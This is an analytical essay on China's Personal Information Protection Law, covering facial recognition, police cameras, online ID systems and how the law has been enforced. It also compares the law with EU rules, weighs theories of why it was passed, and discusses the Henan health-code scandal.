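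The showroom films her as she walks in so that its sales staff know whether she has visited before and how to pitch her a flat. She has signed nothing and may only be looking, so no contract can justify the scan. Like the zoo, the showroom must give her an explanation and get her separate consent before the software identifies her, which is hard to do with a camera over the door. If the showroom counts as a public place, Article 26 also applies, and her consent can widen how the showroom uses the images but cannot justify installing the equipment. A camera put up only to recognise buyers would then be unlawful, while one put up to deter thieves could be lawful, and the sales staff could ask visitors for permission to use its pictures. If the software also quoted her an unreasonably worse price than other buyers, it would break Article 24. She has the same remedies as at the zoo, but they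 are of little use if she never learns about the scan. A public interest suit by prosecutors under Article 70 may be more realistic.

On the street outside, a police camera compares her face with those on a list of wanted people. The police don't need anyone's consent for this. A sign must mark the camera, but the police need not tell her that software has checked her face, or what they have kept, if doing so would impede their work. They may use the images for public security, within their statutory duties, a purpose that covers almost everything they want to do but almost nothing the showroom wants to do. If they keep her image without good reason, she has a right to have it deleted, but she is unlikely to know that they have it. She can complain to a higher office, which may discipline the officers, or she can try to persuade a court to hear a claim for compensation.

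Lin's showroom is a good example of what the law prohibits, and the police camera shows how it can leave state surveillance largely intact.

### The comparison with Europe

The PIPL's wording is not unusually lenient toward the police by European standards. The GDPR does not apply when the police use data to prevent or investigate crime. A separate EU directive, adopted in 2016, covers that work, and national security is largely left to each member state. The GDPR also lets member states decide whether regulators can fine public bodies. The Chinese law is broader in one respect, because it covers the police as well as businesses such as zoos and showrooms.

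The European directive gives people some protection that the PIPL lacks. European police may use biometric data to identify someone only when strictly necessary, and if they refuse to show people their data, a supervisory authority can check it on their behalf. A Chinese citizen can complain to a regulator under Article 65, but has no right to have an independent body check the data.

The larger difference is who enforces the rules. EU law requires data protection authorities to be independent of the government. In 2021 Sweden's authority fined the national police for using Clearview AI, a facial recognition service built on photographs gathered from the internet. China's main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, is also the office of a Communist Party commission. NPC Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* lists the Cyberspace Administration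 as one of the law's two principal drafters. Article 60 leaves other departments to supervise data protection within their own fields, so the police have a large part in supervising themselves.

European courts can also rule against security agencies. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that member states could not make telecoms companies hand over everyone's traffic and location data to intelligence services. It rejected Britain's argument that national security put the matter outside EU law. European intelligence agencies still keep many secrets, and their supervision varies by country. But copying the European directive into the PIPL word for word would change little in China without a regulator or court able to enforce it against the police.

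### Cameras and online identity since 2025

China's State Council presented its 34-article regulation on public security cameras, which took effect on 1 April 2025, as protection for both privacy and public security. *Regulations on the Management of the Public Security Video Imaging Information System* (Backer, 2025) reproduces the full text, which adds detail to Article 26 of the PIPL. The regulation bans cameras in hotel rooms, dormitories, toilets and changing rooms. Operators of the main public systems must control who can view footage and record each viewer's name, employer and reason for viewing. Backer notes that the regulation covers images but not sound.

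The regulation also gives the state more control over cameras it does not own. Local governments build the systems on main roads and in squares, while the operators of shopping centres, tourist sites, schools, hospitals and stations must build their own in areas that affect public security. Government departments guide the choice of key locations. Operators must keep footage for at least 30 days, then delete what has served its purpose. They must also give the local police the location, number and type of their cameras. Beijing's police bureau told operators with existing systems to register by 1 July 2025 on a website run by the police ministry.

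State organs can then view or take the footage for law enforcement, emergencies and other statutory duties. They must follow the powers and procedures set out in other laws and take no more than they need, but the regulation does not itself require a warrant or the operator's agreement. An ordinary person needs the operator's agreement to see footage, and a reason such as protecting someone's life or property. This complicates Lin's division between companies and the state, because the state requires companies to collect some of their data, such as a zoo's security footage, and can then take it.

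A business that installs a camera where it has no right to, and refuses to correct this, faces a small fine of up to 20,000 yuan (about US$2,760), although serious misuse of the footage can bring the PIPL's much larger penalties. If the police break the rules, their superiors order a correction and discipline those responsible, unless the conduct amounts to a crime. Anyone may report the police, but the regulation creates no outside body to receive the report.

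The national online identity system moves data in the same direction. Chinese internet companies must verify their users' real names, so many firms hold copies of people's identity details. Six government departments, including the police ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, issued rules for an alternative, and these took effect on 15 July 2025. Users who apply get an "internet certificate" and an "internet code" of letters and digits. According to *New measure to ensure online safety* (Wang, 2025), the code contains no readable information about the person's identity. If someone chooses to use these, a company may not demand other identity details unless the law requires it or the user agrees. If the company doesn't need to keep those details, the state's platform shows it only whether the identity is genuine.

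This follows from the PIPL, since Article 62 directs the Cyberspace Administration to promote public services for online identity. It is also a good way to enforce minimum collection against companies, because a hacker cannot steal an identity card number from a shopping app that never had it. According to Biometric Update's *China approves cyberspace IDs as part of federated identity scheme*, the state platform may collect only what it strictly needs to verify people. Zheng Fang, a professor at Tsinghua University, explains in Yangcheng Evening News' *什么是网号、网证？* (2026) that people's identity details are held on the state's platform, which companies contact for each check. He presents this as a safeguard, but it also means the platform could learn which services a person uses.

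Chinese Human Rights Defenders and ARTICLE 19 warned in *China's Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025) that the internet ID system would restrict expression and hinder activists. A critic quoted in *China Introduces National Cyber ID Amid Privacy Concerns* (2025), which Chinese Human Rights Defenders posted, feared that officials could erase someone's whole online existence by revoking a certificate, whereas a person banned from one platform could previously use others. That danger depends on how far the system replaces other ways of logging in, which so far is limited. By July 2026, 40 million people had enrolled, in a country with more than a billion internet users, and the system had carried out 280 million checks, about seven per enrolled person, according to the police ministry's internet security bureau (2026). The service is free and voluntary, but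 people could find it hard to avoid even without a law making it compulsory, because 25 laws, rules and policy documents now mention it and the 2025 facial recognition measures encourage businesses to prefer it when they verify faces.

In November 2026 eleven agencies published *分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定* (2026), rules for a "distributed digital identity" that people could use across industries and platforms. The system would store credentials using blockchain, a type of shared ledger, and the rules describe users as managing their own identity information. Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China: New Digital ID Rules Deepen State Control Over Identity Online* (2026) argues that the system will further tighten state control over personal data and probably erode what is left of online anonymity. Registration is again voluntary, and many organisations will be able to issue and check credentials, but the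 police ministry must first confirm the identity of any Chinese citizen who registers.

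## Why the government passed the law and how it has been enforced

Kuo asked Lin whether the PIPL was "rank hypocrisy", coming from a government that watches its citizens so closely. Lin thought the law was practical, because the Party holds no competitive elections but still has to stay in power and cannot risk a riot or a huge protest. People had been angry about leaked data for years, and the leadership knew it. Since the law left the security agencies free to collect data, she thought the Party could ease that anger and keep its own surveillance. She was more guarded with Chan, calling the law "at least in part" an attempt to deal with leaks by telecom companies, internet firms and banks.

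This would also explain why the Party encouraged complaints about privacy as long as they targeted companies. It can take credit for punishing a company, but when people complain about the police, it can only blame itself. *Authoritarian Privacy* (2024), Mark Jia's study of why China adopted privacy laws, describes an example. In March 2018 Robin Li, co-founder of the search company Baidu, said that Chinese people were more willing than others to trade privacy for convenience. Thousands of internet users objected. One compared his claim to saying that Chinese people are more willing to eat caterpillars because a diner who kept asking for beef gave in when the restaurant had only caterpillars. The next day CCTV took the users' side and called for stronger rules.

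According to Friedemann's notes from *Surveillance State*, the Party had a second motive, to gain control over technology companies and the data they had amassed. For years it had let them do much as they pleased if they obeyed censorship orders. That changed after October 2020, when Jack Ma, founder of the online shopping company Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. In early November the authorities halted the share sale of Ant, the payments company Ma controlled, two days before trading was due to start. (Ant had planned to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong, not in the United States as the notes say.) A news outlet with political connections accused Ant of collecting too much consumer data. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about US$2.8 billion).

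This quarrel probably did not produce the law. Work on a privacy law had begun in the early 2000s, and legislators published the first draft on 21 October 2020, three days before Ma's speech. That draft already contained the fine of up to 5 per cent of turnover. But the second draft, published in April 2021, added special duties for the largest internet platforms, so the crackdown may well have influenced the final text.

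Jia told ChinaFile that technology firms had sometimes refused to share data with government agencies, saying that the agencies had no legal basis for asking. He expected such refusals to become rarer, partly because the PIPL, though it restricts what companies do with data, sets out the legal grounds for these requests more clearly, and partly because the crackdown had made firms more compliant.

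### Other explanations

Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, accepts that economic growth, foreign policy and national security played a part, but he thinks public grievance explains the law better. The economic argument is that people shop more online when they trust companies with their data, but China's online shopping market overtook America's in 2013, before most of China's privacy rules existed. A law resembling the GDPR could help Chinese firms receive data from abroad and give China more say over global rules, but these benefits don't explain why drafting began before the country's leaders treated data as a strategic resource. Keeping personal data from foreign spies is also useful, but most of the data thefts that the authorities pursue have little to do with national security.

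Public discontent had more obvious effects. In 2016 a fraudster used the personal details of Xu Yuyu, an 18-year-old from a poor family in Shandong, to trick her out of her university fees. She died of a heart attack after learning of the fraud. Her death caused an outcry, and the head of the university she was about to attend called for a personal information law. A Party notice for the 2021 new year holidays listed violations of personal information among the risks to social stability. Xi Jinping, the Party's leader, mentioned the protection of personal information once in his report to the 2022 Party congress, alongside food and drug safety.

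Much of this evidence comes from officials' public statements, and officials would probably describe a new law as care for the people whatever their reasons for passing it. Jia told ChinaFile that Party documents rarely hide geopolitical goals, yet official writing about the PIPL hardly mentions them. This gives reasonable grounds for doubting that foreign policy was a major motive, but it is less convincing on control over companies, which officials have good reason to present as consumer protection.

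Jia also describes the threats to privacy differently from Lin, who distinguishes between companies and the state. In Jia's account, the central leadership presents itself as protecting privacy from criminals, greedy firms and careless local governments, without counting itself among the threats. This can explain why Beijing would punish a city government over data, which is hard to explain with Lin's distinction.

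Kuo offered Lin another explanation, from the technology policy analyst Kendra Schaefer. As he retold it, China has to secure its data before companies can trade it, so the new laws prepare for a data market. The government had named data as a factor of production, alongside land, labour and capital. But Kuo was talking mainly about the Data Security Law, also passed in 2021, and the explanation suits that law better. The PIPL's rule on separate consent makes personal data harder to sell, although the law still allows trade in anonymised data. Lin said she saw the matter "a little differently" and returned to the subject of public anger.

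The law may also entrench large firms, which can better afford lawyers and engineers. Zhang Xinbao, a scholar who took part in the drafting, said that the law's largest effect on data handlers would be high compliance costs, and Jia notes that such costs can hurt small businesses more. Legislators probably did not intend to protect the largest platforms, since they gave them extra duties.

Records of the leadership's private discussions might show why the government passed the law, but they are secret, so the next best evidence is the pattern of enforcement. Regulators responding to public anger would probably pursue whatever annoys ordinary users, including obscure apps, and continue after the big companies have submitted. If regulators mainly want control, they would likely concentrate on powerful firms and lose interest once those firms comply. A government building a data market would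 loosen the consent rules wherever they obstructed trade. If the law entrenches large firms, small ones would probably have closed or lost users to them after it took effect.

### Enforcement against companies

Didi, China's biggest ride-hailing company, received the largest penalty. In July 2022 the Cyberspace Administration fined it 8.026 billion yuan (about US$1.2 billion), which was between 4 and 5 per cent of its annual turnover and close to the PIPL's limit. The regulator also fined Didi's chairman and its president 1 million yuan each, the most the law allows for an individual. It found that Didi had improperly collected nearly 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums, 107 million pieces of passengers' facial recognition data and 1.4 million pieces of information about family relationships.

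The case fits several explanations. The investigation began as a cybersecurity review two days after Didi sold shares in New York, reportedly against regulators' advice. Didi's records could also have revealed the movements of government officials. Much of the conduct took place before the PIPL came into force, and Jia points out that the law could not technically apply to it. He concludes that the regulator overstated privacy as a reason for the fine, but that its concern was not a sham.

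Most enforcement consists of campaigns against apps, which began in October 2019, two years before the PIPL took effect. *Privacy Law Enforcement Under Centralized Governance* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains how they work. Government agencies or their contractors test apps already on sale, while app stores check new ones. A company whose app fails gets a short time to fix it, for example five working days. If it does not, the agencies may name the app in public or have the stores remove it. By June 2022 the industry ministry had reviewed more than 3.22 million apps, and the stores had removed at least 3,000, or about one in a thousand. Removal is a last resort and many companies may have fixed their apps in time, so the low share does not prove that the ministry was lenient.

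Jing and colleagues also interviewed 18 engineers who had worked on apps during the campaigns. They generally thought the campaigns had reduced the number of intrusive apps and made their colleagues more aware of privacy. But they complained that different stores sent them contradictory reports on the same app, and worried that some developers hid violations from reviewers. They also said that stores checked popular apps more strictly than unpopular ones, which is some evidence against the idea that enforcement favours large firms. Most of the engineers came from online groups about privacy compliance, so they may have taken the subject more seriously than others in the industry.

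In *Before and after China's new Data Laws*, Kollnig, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared versions of 634 Chinese iPhone apps from early 2020 with versions from October 2021. The share that asked for consent rose from 21.8 to 45.5 per cent. But 77 per cent of the apps that asked in 2021 let users answer only yes or no, and these apps usually closed if the user said no. Many of them probably did not comply with Article 16 of the PIPL, which limits such refusals of service.

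Tracking barely changed. The older versions of the apps contacted an average of 3.7 tracking domains before the user had agreed to anything, and the newer versions contacted 3.4. The average number of tracking libraries, which are pieces of outside code that can collect data on users, rose from 4.7 to 4.9. About three-quarters of the apps could share data with Tencent, the owner of WeChat.

Kollnig and colleagues do not claim that the law caused the changes, which would be hard to establish because the newer app versions date from just before the PIPL took effect. Companies may have been preparing for the law or responding to the earlier app campaigns. The timing also means the study can't show whether the law later entrenched Tencent or any other large firm. It does show that companies added consent boxes more readily than they stopped tracking people.

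Since 1 May 2025, the government has also required any company that holds data on more than 10 million people to audit its compliance at least once every two years. The company may do the audit itself, so outsiders learn little from the result, but regulators can order an audit by an outside firm after a large leak. In September 2025 the police announced a penalty against Dior's Shanghai company, which had suffered a leak that May. They found that it had sent customers' data to France without the required safeguards or separate consent.

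The campaigns continued in 2026. Xinhua's *China cracks down on apps for infringement of personal information* (2026) reports that a campaign begun in April had penalised more than 400 apps and software kits by mid-August, with some removed from app stores. The authorities had also told more than 4,000 to fix problems and publicly named over 1,100. ChinaTechNews' *China Flags 82 Apps Including Financial and Healthcare Platforms for Illegal Data* (2026) reports that they named another 82 in September. The most common fault, found in 49 of these, was failing to explain what data was collected by third-party software embedded in the app. Twenty lacked a clear privacy notice at the start or used pre-ticked consent boxes. The list included a children's picture-book app, a parking service and the patient portals of several university hospitals.

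That month the Cyberspace Administration also publicised a case much like Lin's example of the property showroom. A real estate company in Chongqing had installed more than ten cameras and stored over 5,000 pieces of facial data, which it used to identify customers and match them with agents. The local regulator fined the company because it had not properly informed customers or obtained their separate consent. HexCode (2026), in *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases*, a newsletter on Chinese data law, called it the first publicly reported penalty its author had seen that directly involved Article 26, the rule on cameras in public places. If so, nearly five years passed before such a case became public. However, a court in Zhejiang had already ruled against an estate agency for collecting face data without consent. At the court's suggestion, the local market regulator then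 fined the agency and made surprise inspections of similar businesses.

The police investigate the trade in stolen data. Xinhua reports that between 2020 and 2024 they solved more than 40,000 cases involving personal information. In some of ten cases that they publicised in August 2026, insiders helped criminals obtain data, according to People's Daily's *China strengthens privacy protection as infringement cases revealed* (2026).

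This pattern supports Lin's first explanation more than her book's second. Beijing had eased pressure on the big technology companies by 2023, yet regulators were still pursuing parking apps and pre-ticked boxes three years later, and the Party gains little political control from either. Agencies may also like campaigns because they produce impressive numbers to report. Jia told ChinaFile that the leadership might relax enforcement if the economy worsened, since it could lose more support in a slump than it would win through strict privacy rules. The 2026 campaign shows little sign of such a relaxation so far.

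### Complaints against the state

Public prosecutors have applied privacy rules to state bodies, usually by sending them written suggestions. In an administrative public interest case, the prosecutor first suggests that the agency follow the law, and can sue if it does not. Prosecutors filed 147 public interest cases of all kinds about personal information in 2019 and 5,188 in the first nine months of 2022. When the national prosecutor's office published 11 model cases in April 2021, more than half involved suggestions to state bodies, and every agency complied.

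Most of these agencies had failed to supervise others, such as tutoring companies that leaked pupils' data. In one of the few cases about an agency's own conduct, a county agricultural bureau in Jiangxi published a list of farm machinery subsidies that included the identity numbers, addresses and bank accounts of more than 1,000 farmers. It took the details down after the prosecutor intervened. Jia told ChinaFile that the sanctions he had seen against state bodies were often for accidents of this kind. He guessed that the PIPL's drafters had more serious abuses in mind and that the authorities were being cautious while the law was new.

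The legislature restrained the police at least once before the PIPL. Rules in Gansu and Inner Mongolia allowed traffic police to search drivers' phone records after an accident, and many drivers complained online about such searches. In 2019 the national legislature's legal office found that the rules violated citizens' freedom and privacy of correspondence, and both regions repealed them. So the central government will sometimes side with the public against the police, at least over a local power it can easily do without.

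Citizens who sue on their own behalf have achieved little. In August 2023, Jia searched for the PIPL in the national database of judgments and found 165 entries. Only one was an administrative case, the type in which people challenge government decisions. The database is incomplete, so the true number may be higher. A Beijing resident sued a residents' committee, a neighbourhood body that helps carry out government policy, for misusing personal information. The resident lost, and the city's high court refused a retrial in 2023 because the Civil Code protects those who use personal information in the public interest.

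Chan asked Lin whether a prominent lawsuit against the government over facial recognition could turn people against surveillance. Lin replied that "the 'ifs' loom large", since the Party would first have to let the case proceed. She added that local officials are so often corrupt or capricious that people might prefer to be ruled by an algorithm, even a biased one. Some people do worry more about the state, such as Lao Dongyan, who campaigned against face scans on the Beijing subway and wrote that her real concern was abuse by public authorities, not companies. But censors can silence such critics, as Lao's suspension from Weibo showed. The Shanghai police have never publicly accounted for the leak of their database.

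### The Henan health codes

In April 2022 several rural banks in Henan froze their customers' deposits. In June, depositors who planned to protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, found that their health codes had turned red. The city's investigators counted 1,317 people with false red codes. Of these, 871 were outside Zhengzhou and had scanned a venue code from the city that someone had sent them. In 2020 the Cyberspace Administration had banned the use of data collected for disease control for any other purpose.

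The story spread quickly on Chinese social media, and even Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Party newspaper *Global Times*, criticised the officials. On 22 June the city's discipline inspectors announced punishments for five of them. The most senior lost his posts, and the others received lesser penalties such as demotion or a demerit. These punishments resemble what the PIPL prescribes for state organs, but the Party's own inspectors handled the case rather than a data regulator.

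The red codes did not stop the protests. On 10 July about a thousand depositors gathered outside the central bank's branch in Zhengzhou, where men in plain clothes attacked them. The next day the authorities promised to start repaying the smaller deposits. The promise supports Lin's view that the Party has to respond to public anger, although the depositors were mainly angry about their savings.

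The affair fits less well with her view that anger over privacy rarely reaches the state. The culprits were officials, the abuse involved personal data, and people were able to complain about it openly. Jia's account explains the outcome better, because Beijing could treat the affair as the misconduct of a few people in one city. The punishments did not change the health code system, which stayed in use for almost six more months.

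Lin thought the pandemic had changed public feeling. She told Chan that Omicron spread too fast for the surveillance system to track, so the government used its technology to enforce mass lockdowns. The lockdowns wrecked the economy and left people struggling to get food, and anger surged. In October 2022 a protester hung a banner from a Beijing bridge calling for Xi's removal. In an interview with China Leadership Monitor, published on 1 December, Chin and Lin said that people were chafing at the government's scrutiny and control, but that it was too early to know whether the outrage would reach "escape velocity".

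By then protests had broken out in several cities, and some of the crowds criticised the central leadership directly. The government abandoned most of its controls on 7 December. It was plainly aware of the public's anger, but people were far angrier about confinement, hunger and lost income than about data. They hated the health codes mainly because the codes determined who could leave home.

Some officials nevertheless saw that people wanted their data deleted. In March 2023 the city of Wuxi deleted more than a billion pieces of personal data it had collected during the pandemic. It invited auditors and notaries to check the deletion, a step no court had required of the zoo in Guo's case.
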